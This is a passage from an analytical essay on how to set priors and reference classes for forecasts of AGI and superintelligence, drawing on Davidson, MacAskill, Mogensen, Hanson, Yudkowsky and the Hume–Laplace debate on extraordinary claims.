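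| AGI by | Davidson's best guess (range) | Karnofsky's forecast | Ratio needed from the best guess | Ratio needed from the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | more than 10% | 1.3 | 11 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 7 | 32 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 | 38 |

Both researchers and computation have increased since Davidson wrote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the budget that Davidson cautiously assumed for 2036 was reached 13 years early. The growth in computation since 2021 raises the prior only to the extent that we expect it to continue, because the attempts made so far have all failed if no system yet meets Davidson's definition of AGI. Suppose, as a round figure, that the largest system of 2026 used a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3. If growth continued at that pace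 until 2036, the optimist's chance of AGI in those ten years would be 5/25.7, or 19%. If growth stopped, the chance would be zero, because on this measure there would be no more attempts. The estimate based on researcher-years is even less sensitive to growth. If researcher-years grew by 21% a year instead of 11%, Davidson's central figure would rise only from 8% to 11%.

The method also leaves out what AI systems can do. It treats 2021 to 2026 as five more years without AGI, and would do the same if AI had not improved at all. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a figure that people could then update. He warned that this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. That warning applies less now that the systems are far more capable. His estimates are still usable as a prior, but quoting his 8% today as a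 forecast for 2036 would be a mistake.

### Two centuries of steady growth

If AI transformed the world, the economy would presumably grow much faster. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, and at 3% it doubles every 23 years. In a separate report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, Davidson defined "explosive" as more than 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Growth in the richest countries has slowed lately. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable ground for doubt, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

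We can roughly quantify that doubt with the rule of succession. If we count 200 years without explosive growth as failures and again set p at 1/300, the chance of seeing it between 2021 and 2100 is 79/578, or 14%. If we count from the beginnings of civilisation, about 10,000 years ago, the chance is 0.8%. But the longer count includes the period that defenders of explosive growth like to cite, because growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years.

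The economist David Roodman fitted a model to that long history. Its central idea is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A doubling that takes 100 years would be followed by doublings of 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on, so the economy would double infinitely many times within 200 years. No real economy can do that, but growth could fall well short of it and still be explosive. Roodman's curve, projected forward, reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

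Economists have several objections. Some doubt that the data show continuous acceleration, and see a few separate eras, each with its own growth rate. Roodman himself said that his model could not fully accommodate anything as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, and that his projection should be read loosely. One link in the loop has also broken, because richer people now have fewer children. Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. Davidson cites work by Charles Jones and Nicholas Bloom that found that the number of researchers rose exponentially through the twentieth century while the technology they worked on improved at a roughly constant rate. Bottlenecks are another problem. If a machine instantly does eight hours of a ten-hour project, the other two hours limit the speedup to five times, however capable the machine becomes.

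The usual answer is that AI could replace the missing people, so that higher output would again produce more researchers. That may be true, but it assumes that AGI will arrive, which is the point in question, so Roodman's curve can't do much to raise the prior for AGI. The curve does show that two centuries of steady growth are a poor reason to lower the prior, since those centuries are very unusual compared with the thousands of years before them, and may prove just as unusual compared with the future. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be about 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, according to MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Growth must therefore slow down eventually, whether or not it speeds up first. Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible.

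The economic record is better evidence of what AI would do than of whether anyone will build it. A superintelligence that was expensive to run, or that governments tightly restricted, might exist for decades without raising economic growth to 30%.

### Should our own century be the decisive one?

Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because it may decide who or what runs the world from now on. He writes that his own hesitation came mostly from the number of centuries, which makes it unlikely that any given one is the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on whom we count as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the prior for any one of them is between 1/100,000 and 1/1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below one in ten million.

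The philosopher William MacAskill has developed this idea most carefully. He measures people's influence by how much good they can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it for later. He considers the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He sets the prior using the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the whole population. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so your prior for being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your prior for being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is still one in a hundred million, and raising that to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about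 10 million. By comparison, MacAskill estimates a ratio of about 3 for a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance.

He also finds the claim "fishy", which is different from merely improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we believe our eyes when somebody deals one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain what we see much better. Bad reasoning could likewise easily explain why someone believes they live at the most important moment in history. Suppose that everyone who really lives at such a moment notices it, and that one in a thousand careful thinkers at other times mistakenly concludes the same. Reaching that conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises a prior of one in a hundred million to only one in 100,000.

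MacAskill names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as targets of this argument. They think the first superintelligence could lock in its own values, or its makers' values, forever. MacAskill argues that if their view implies that people alive today are the most influential ever, anyone who can't accept that conclusion has to reject their view.

He accepts that our time is unusual. We live on a single planet, where one group can still reach everybody, and technology is advancing at a rate that can't last. He says that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly, that is one in a thousand for each century. Karnofsky reaches the same figure in a similar way. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that civilisation will begin to spread across the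 galaxy in the next 100 centuries, so each century has about a 1/1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, but that estimate is 15–30%, which is 150 to 300 times 1/1,000. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430 to close the gap.

The philosopher Toby Ord rejected MacAskill's prior because an event such as extinction or a permanent fixing of values rules out later ones. The chance that the first such event falls in a given century should therefore shrink as we look further ahead, instead of staying level until some arbitrary end. Ord applied the rule of succession, which gives a chance of about 1/2,000 for the next century after 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without a decisive event, or half that on a variant he prefers. He then counted lifetimes instead of centuries, because people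 make history. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% on his variant.

MacAskill replied that Ord's prior depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and that it would have led us to expect that the most influential people lived long ago. Both complaints seem fair. Switching from centuries to lifetimes multiplied Ord's figure by a hundred, which makes the prior hard to trust. But MacAskill's figure depends just as heavily on how many people he expects to live in the future.

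Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a mistake in that dependence. MacAskill built a huge future population into the claim itself, but most people who think our time is decisive think so because there may be no future population at all. If we are unsure how many people there will be, we have to work out the chance for each possible number and then average the chances, rather than divide one by the average number. Suppose you are equally likely to be at a dinner for ten or in a stadium with a million people. The average crowd is about 500,000, but your chance of being the tallest person there is about 5%, nearly all of it from the dinner.

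Andreas Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, the million most influential people make up one in 7,700 of that generation, so the prior for being among them is at least 0.1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. For centuries instead of people, a 10% chance of extinction in this one gives a prior of at least 10% that it is the most influential of those that remain, because the last century is automatically the most influential of those remaining.

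The 10% itself needs justifying, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of superintelligence. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, but he attributes almost two-thirds of that to badly aligned AI, so using the whole figure to set a prior for claims about AI would be circular. Without AI, his estimate is about 6%, and other people would put it much lower.

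MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on priors. People have become more influential over time because they know more, so people who know more than we do will probably be more influential still. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could hardly have known how to help the distant future. Mogensen objects that the argument relies mainly on the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of claim that the self-sampling assumption makes improbable. Even if MacAskill is right about influence, his argument is a reason to save money for wiser descendants, and has little bearing on whether somebody will build a superintelligence in the meantime.

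A very low prior is a fault only if nothing that people could realistically observe would overcome it. Karnofsky complains more generally that some people presumably do live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. But everybody who buys a lottery ticket should expect to lose, including the winner, who finds out otherwise by checking the numbers.

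### The leverage penalty

That fault is purest in a puzzle from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply even a tiny probability by enough deaths, it seems that you ought to pay. If you refuse, he can name a larger number. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

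The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule for setting this probability, now called the leverage penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of very many others, so the starting probability should fall as the number of people at stake rises. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* describes it as roughly a 1 in 10<sup>n</sup> chance that someone will have the power to affect 10<sup>n</sup> people. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

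The rule works quite well for ordinary numbers. It predicts that about eight of the world's eight billion people can affect a billion others, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Ordinary evidence can also overcome the low priors it sets. The prior that a random person can affect a billion others is one in a billion, but we stop doubting it as soon as we learn that she is the president of the United States. The rule breaks down with absurdly large numbers. In a later dialogue by Yudkowsky, which *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* retells, the victim asks "who am I to have such a great impact upon events?" and puts the probability at about one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than anyone could write down. Nothing a human could see or hear would overcome that prior, so the victim would have to keep refusing even if the stranger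 proved his powers in front of him.

Some people who work on AI safety do claim enormous leverage. If a trillion trillion future lives depend on what a few thousand researchers do in the next decade, each researcher has influence over more lives than almost anyone in history, and the penalty on their claim is severe. But this penalty is another form of MacAskill's argument. Both rest on the fact that hardly anybody in a large population can be in a position to decide everybody's fate, so a critic may use either, but not both.

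The leverage penalty also applies only to claims about a particular person's power, and someone can forecast that a company will build a superintelligence by 2050 without claiming any. A retired bus driver who makes that forecast and expects to have no say in the matter incurs no penalty. A safety researcher should doubt that her own work will make the difference, but it would be strange if she had to think the same machine less likely to exist because she hoped to influence it.

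### Which priors call for overwhelming evidence?

The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio needed to bring each prior up to 50%.

| Claim | Prior | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 (Davidson's best guess) | 20% | 4 |
| AGI by 2100 (Davidson's low end) | 5% | 19 |
| AGI by 2036 (Davidson's low end) | 1% | 99 |
| Growth above 30% a year by 2100, counting 200 years | 14% | 6 |
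| The same, counting 10,000 years | 0.8% | about 130 |
| This is the decisive century (Ord, counting lifetimes) | 2.5–5% | 19–39 |
| This is the decisive century (Karnofsky) | 1/1,000 | 999 |
| We are among the million most influential people (Mogensen's example) | 1 in 77,000 | about 77,000 |
| The same (MacAskill, with a hundred trillion people to come) | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million |

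On MacAskill's reference figures, a ratio above 100 counts as "decisive" evidence. Most of the claims about the decisive century need evidence that strong, but the claims about AGI don't. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, so its prior must be lower. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and superintelligence has an even chance of following by then, the prior for superintelligence is 10% and the ratio needed to reach even odds is 9. If the chance that it follows is only one in ten, the prior is 2% and the ratio needed is 49. Those ratios require substantial evidence, but they are far below the millions that people seem to have in mind when they call the idea absurd.

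The low priors can still affect the higher ones. The chance that this century is decisive is at least the chance of superintelligence this century multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would make it decisive. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance and a decisive century a 1/1,000 chance must therefore think that superintelligence would have at most a 1% chance of making the century decisive. Most people would find 1% too low for a machine that can out-think everyone, so they would have to lower the 10%, as MacAskill wants, or raise the 1/1,000.

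A good reason to raise the 1/1,000 is that it treats our century much like any other in the next hundred thousand years. Davidson's figure takes into account that people invented programmable computers less than a century ago and are now putting enormous effort into AI. A prior based on more of what we know should normally be preferred to one based on less. But Davidson's figure is a prior for AGI and doesn't cover whether AGI would determine the future of the galaxy. A forecaster who says that it would, and that we can foresee this, still has to answer MacAskill's low prior and his suspicion of bad reasoning.

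## Which past predictions should it be compared with?

Counting the years in which attempts to build the machine failed gives a prior for its arrival, but critics more often count failed predictions. People have predicted for thousands of years that the world was about to change completely, and the critics say they have always been wrong. How much this should lower confidence in superintelligence depends on which predictions are counted.

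Much simpler questions raise the same difficulty. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men live to 68 on average. In his family, his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. He is also a dictator, a dictator of a small country, and the dictator of a small nuclear power who knows that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and died violently. Kim belongs to all these classes, and each suggests a different lifespan. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, recommends combining the proposed classes into a smaller, more relevant one. But each added condition removes cases, and a class specific enough to be relevant would contain only Kim.

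The problem is worst for a single forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes finding one individual's probability from making many such predictions. An insurer with a million customers can group them in several ways, see where the groupings give different predictions, and wait to find out which was wrong. Superintelligence will arrive once, if at all, so nobody can test a grouping this way beforehand.

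### Where the outside view earned its reputation

In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long the textbook would take to finish, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that none he could recall had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. Fox already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it was as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight years, and the ministry never used it.

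In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found the same pattern on a large scale when they compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was about 45% for railways and 20% for roads. A finance minister who hears that a new railway will cost £1 billion can therefore start from an estimate of £1.45 billion without knowing the project's details.

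In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes similar experiments on everyday plans. People who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early and handed them in one day early. Researchers also asked them when they had finished such work in the past, and they said one day before the deadline.

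Yudkowsky compares these forecasts to drawing one more ball from a barrel after drawing many. There are many past cases with known outcomes, and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. Much the same causes affect the outcome each time, so a student who explains why this essay will be different is probably wrong. The reference classes proposed for superintelligence meet these conditions much less well.

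### Prophecies of a new world

The LessWrong user taw put belief in the "Singularity" in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Yudkowsky takes "Singularity" here to mean the intelligence explosion. He says taw gave this class a success rate of 0% and thought that alone was enough to dismiss the belief.

Many religious prophecies have failed. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844, and his followers waited in vain through 22 October of that year. In 1856 a Xhosa girl in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that the dead would rise and the settlers would vanish if her people killed their cattle. They killed several hundred thousand cattle, and tens of thousands of people starved. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced the Rapture for 21 May 2011, and when the day passed he moved the end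 of the world to October. Dawson (1999) reviews some thirty years of research on how such groups cope with failed prophecies.

Even if every past prophecy in a class has failed, the base rate should not be set at zero. By Laplace's rule, after 200 failures and no successes, the next prophecy has a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. That is a sensible prior for someone who knows only that the prophecy belongs to this class. Miller's neighbours also knew that he had got his date from an ancient text with no causal connection to the event, so they could have assigned a much lower probability.

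The record is more mixed if it includes secular prophecies. In 1887 Friedrich Engels predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would slaughter one another, old states would collapse and dozens of monarchs would lose their crowns. He was right about all of that. He also thought the war would create the conditions for the final victory of the working class, which was much less accurate. He based his prediction of the war on alliances, armies and railways, but the workers' victory was what his movement hoped for.

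Few people would think to include Engels's prediction of war in a list of prophecies of a new world. We tend to reclassify prophecies that come true as something else, such as history or military analysis, which leaves only the failures in the category. A fair count would have to select prophecies without regard to whether they came true, and nobody has made one.

### False alarms and coffee

Past warnings about new technologies are another class to compare with, and critics often cite just one of them. For example, they argue that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander has heard versions of this argument so often that in 2024 he tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

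Alexander first considered whether the story might work as an existence proof. It shows that an alarm can be false, but that refutes only someone completely certain that AI is dangerous, and hardly anyone is. Or the story might be meant to remind people of all the other panics that came to nothing. The critic then needs to show that needless panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Finally, Alexander treated the story as one piece of evidence among many, like the fact that one side in a war has good tanks. Such a fact is some evidence if it was picked at random, but almost none if an advocate went looking for it. An advocate who wants a false alarm will find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

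Alexander was still puzzled that anyone finds the argument convincing, but he noticed that people on his own side also rely on one chosen case when they quote Rutherford's "moonshine" remark to show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

Coffee is not a clear example of a mistaken fear. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Charles II tried to close England's in 1675 for that reason. In July 1789, Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before the Bastille fell.

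Critics get little support from the closest thing to a count of false alarms, a 2013 review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that only four were clear cases of governments regulating a danger that didn't exist. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had acted on the warning. The review doesn't show that most warnings are true, because its sample leaves out the many fears that nobody took seriously enough to argue about later.

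A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and the most severe damage never happened. A complete count would have to allow for such cases. It would still be evidence only about whether superintelligence is dangerous, not whether it will arrive, since a technology can arrive when predicted and be harmless.

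### What AI researchers predicted

Past forecasts of human-level AI are the most obvious comparison, because they are about nearly the same event. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

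These predictions were bad, but later accounts often make them sound worse. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, found that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known predictions of that time. For example, the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop said only that a summer's work could produce a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed, though people often say that the field's founders expected to solve AI in a summer. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that machines with ordinary human intelligence were at most eight years away, but he insisted that the magazine had misquoted him.

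Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, seems to have been mostly about "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field. Karnofsky concludes that it isn't really fair to describe the history as wave after wave of failed forecasts, and that it gives little reason to demand far more evidence for careful estimates today. He seems right about the number of waves, but the people who were wrong in the first one included the best researchers in the field. A sceptic can fairly ask what today's best researchers know that would keep them from a similar mistake.

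*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. If people give that answer in every decade, another such prediction is almost no evidence about the date. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Critics still repeat the comparison with non-experts, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

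The collection also over-represents people who wanted to publish a date. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions from before 1980, yet Armstrong and Sotala appear to have entered it as a single prediction. According to *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, the research group Grace belongs to, optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. AI Impacts still guesses that AI predictions are fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

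Until something happens, every forecast of it whose date has passed has been wrong, whether the thing is a year away or impossible. This was true of powered flight in 1902 and is true of human-level AI now, so the failed forecasts don't justify a base rate of zero. They add little to the fact that no one has built human-level AI, which is already counted in Davidson's method. They do show that the forecasters were overconfident, which is a reason to give less weight to a researcher who offers a date and no argument.

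Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress too. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he once thought some of his acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. One of them later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. But his examples are people who turned out to be right, and this kind of selection also undermines the coffee argument. Moreover, they were right that AI would matter a great deal, which is a much weaker claim than superintelligence.

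### Farming, industry and whatever comes next

Hanson looks at past events instead of predictions. He sees history as long stretches of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a much faster rate. The table uses his figures, as Yudkowsky gives them, and adds the number of doublings in each period before the next began.

| What was growing | Began | Doubling time | Doublings before the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
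| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, now 15 | not yet known |

Each period grew about 60 to 270 times faster than the one before, judging by their latest doubling times. After a similar jump from today's doubling time of 15 years, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's own extrapolation was a doubling every one to two weeks.

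The chance of another jump by 2100 depends on how one measures time. There have been two jumps, farming and industry, in roughly 10,000 years, which makes the chance about 2% per century. If time is measured in doublings of the economy, there were three jumps in 32 doublings, and there have been perhaps ten more doublings since industry began without another jump, which makes the chance about 7% per doubling. At the present rate the economy would double about five times by 2100, so the chance of a jump by then would be about 30%. Neither figure is very reliable, because both rest on two or three cases.

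Hanson says that these jumps came "with little warning", which limits how much they support predictions of superintelligence. If nobody foresaw farming or industry, history contains several enormous changes but hardly any successful forecasts of them. The next jump might also come from something other than superintelligence.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky suggests a class of his own, which would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers in a world that only evolution had shaped. The lesson would be that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". But he calls trading comparisons like this "reference class tennis" and would rather not play. If AI suddenly improves itself, he says, people will afterwards compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to farming,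 and if nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the prophecies of Daniel. He suspects that people usually start with a conclusion and then search for a class that supports it.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that critics use the phrase "outside view" to end the discussion. Hanson had written that people like inside views because these let them show off inside knowledge, and that we should expect excuses for why the next jump will be an exception. Yudkowsky replied that experiments on homework show that students should stop listening to their own arguments about homework, but not that anyone should stop listening to arguments about self-improving machines.

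In the comments Hanson called this unfair, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw the two views as lying on a continuum, with outside views using features close to the surface, whose value is widely known, and inside views using hidden features and longer chains of inference. He said his main criticisms had been about whether Yudkowsky's abstractions were appropriate. He asked Yudkowsky to explain what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and to look at how others had fared when they tried to use them. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson usually did not try to end discussions. Another reader pointed out that one can expect a certain kind of evidence to be poor and still be willing to hear it.

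Hanson's warning about exceptions applies here. *you are moving out of your reference class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply, because models can now draft a paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. Investors in the late 1990s also thought the internet had made the old rules obsolete. The post may be right, but claims that "this time is different" have often been wrong, so it needs evidence about what the models do.

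In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wanted people to give up the phrase because it had come to cover so many methods. Besides true reference classes, he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a supposed bias, starting from a low prior, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when AI will arrive was on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. Experiments had supported the use of reference classes, but people were giving the other methods the same credit.

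One reviewer disagreed, saying that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and that the distinction had often led him to better predictions. Another kept the terms for the difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Both replies are reasonable, but Kokotajlo's advice is still good for anyone judging an objection to superintelligence. Newport is reporting how the idea strikes him when he calls it outlandish, and cost overruns on railways don't support his reaction. The failed prophecies that taw cites are at least a list that someone could check.

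### Choosing a class, or using several

A reference class is useful to the extent that its members succeed or fail for the same reasons. Curriculum teams overrun because they don't allow for illness, quarrels and paperwork, which the next team will also face. Miller's prediction failed because he took his date from scripture. His failure counts against a forecast of superintelligence based on hope or fiction, but not against one based on measurements of what machines can do.

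The predictions of Simon and Minsky are the closest match by this standard. Both men had seen programs do well at puzzles and proofs, and assumed that seeing, moving and common sense would follow easily. Their computers were also far too weak. Today's forecasters have much more powerful machines, but they could still be generalising from the tasks that are easiest to test.

*Multitudinous outside views* gives a similar example from a tournament for forecasting share prices. Some competitors built models from past prices, and the author easily beat them by using the odds implied by the market for options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. The piece argues that a reference class always depends on some model of how the world works, and that the choice of class matters less when the model is good. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala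 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines five cases, including the Dartmouth proposal, and also finds models superior to expert judgement.

When no class is clearly best, a forecaster can average over several. Suppose there are only two candidates, prophecies at 0.5% and economic jumps at 30% by 2100. If w is the chance that jumps are the right comparison, the average is 30w + 0.5(1 − w) per cent. Some people who combine several forecasters' opinions average the log odds instead, which gives very low figures more influence.

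| Weight on economic jumps | Ordinary average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 15% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 27% | 22% |

The ordinary average fits the question better because the doubt is about which class applies. Getting an estimate below 1% this way requires being more than 98% sure that economic jumps are the wrong comparison. A believer who wants at least 25% must be at least 83% sure that they are the right one. Both levels of confidence are hard to justify. The weights also have to allow for overlap between classes. Otherwise, a critic could split prophecies into Christian, Marxist and flying-saucer classes and give each the same weight as economic jumps.

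### Who is left to keep the record

Predictions of human extinction need separate treatment because if one had come true, nobody would be left to cite it. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a civilisation that has a 50% chance of dying out every thousand years. After 10,000 years, about one civilisation would be left, and its historians would find no extinction in its past. Any surviving historians would find the same thing however great the danger had been, so their record seems to provide no evidence about the danger.

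The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad is a reason to doubt this. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He would be foolish to dismiss his survival just because he could not have observed his own death, since his survival is much more likely if they meant to miss. Our own survival may likewise be some evidence that the past was fairly safe, though philosophers still disagree about how strong that evidence is.

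In any case, the point explains the failure only of predictions that everyone would die. It can't explain Miller's failure, because people would have been alive to see Christ return, and it doesn't apply to disasters that leave survivors, such as plagues and world wars, which have happened often. The record of other species also doesn't depend on our survival. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. But that figure covers only natural causes, since no earlier mammal could build a machine that might replace it.

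## How much evidence does an extraordinary claim need, and how much is there?

The astronomer Carl Sagan said in his 1980 television series *Cosmos* that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". He was talking about visitors from other planets, but critics now often apply it to claims of superintelligence. The maxim is vague about what makes a claim extraordinary and how much evidence would be enough.

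The idea is much older than Sagan. In his 1748 essay on miracles, the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Suppose someone says he saw a dead man come back to life. Hume asks which is less likely, that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. In all our experience the dead stay dead, while witnesses lie and make mistakes every day, so Hume thought that in practice testimony would never be enough to establish a miracle.

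Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied in 1767 that if Hume's comparison were right, nobody should ever believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery ticket. People do believe these reports, even though the odds against the named ticket were many thousands to one and newspapers make mistakes far more often than that. Hume wrote to Price that this way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

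Laplace later worked through two cases that show where each man was right. In the first, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten watches someone draw a ball from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls and reports number 79. If another ball came out, he had 999 false numbers to choose from, so the chance that he would falsely say 79 is only 1 in 9,990. The likelihood ratio is about 9,000, which raises a prior of one in a thousand to 90%. In the second, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and he reports white. If a black ball came out, white was the only false answer he could give, so the chance that he would say it is one in ten. The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the same prior to only 0.9%.

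The event is equally improbable in both cases, but they differ in how likely the same report would be if it were false. Laplace added that the lottery case changes if the witness has a stake in number 79, because he then has a reason to name that number in particular. The same caution applies to a company reporting on its own progress.

### Four meanings of "extraordinary"

Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio needed to support a claim is the odds one wants to reach divided by the prior odds. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 90%, for example, requires evidence that is 891 (9 × 99) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The formula doesn't include how strange the claim is or how much depends on it. An extraordinary claim therefore needs unusually strong evidence if "extraordinary" means that it has a low prior, but the word has at least three other meanings.

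A claim can be extraordinary if it contradicts a known law. Such a claim needs more evidence, because all the observations that support the law lower the claim's prior probability. A perpetual-motion machine has a tiny prior for this reason, but superintelligence contradicts no known law.

A claim can also be extraordinary because it is unfamiliar. Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, but admitted that ice was only outside the prince's experience, not contrary to it. Unfamiliarity counts against a claim only to the extent that unfamiliar claims tend to be false, and the scored forecasts of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein suggest that this effect is usually modest.

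Finally, "extraordinary" can mean momentous. A test for a fatal disease needs to be no more accurate than a test for a harmless one if both diseases are equally common and the doctor wants to be equally sure. (The leverage penalty is an exception, but it applies to claims about one person's power.) The stakes do change how sure someone must be before acting. One of Newport's readers pointed out that people move a space heater away from the curtains without any proof that it would start a fire. A momentous claim can therefore justify easy precautions on weaker evidence than a trivial one, though banning a whole industry would require more.

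### Strong evidence is common, up to a point

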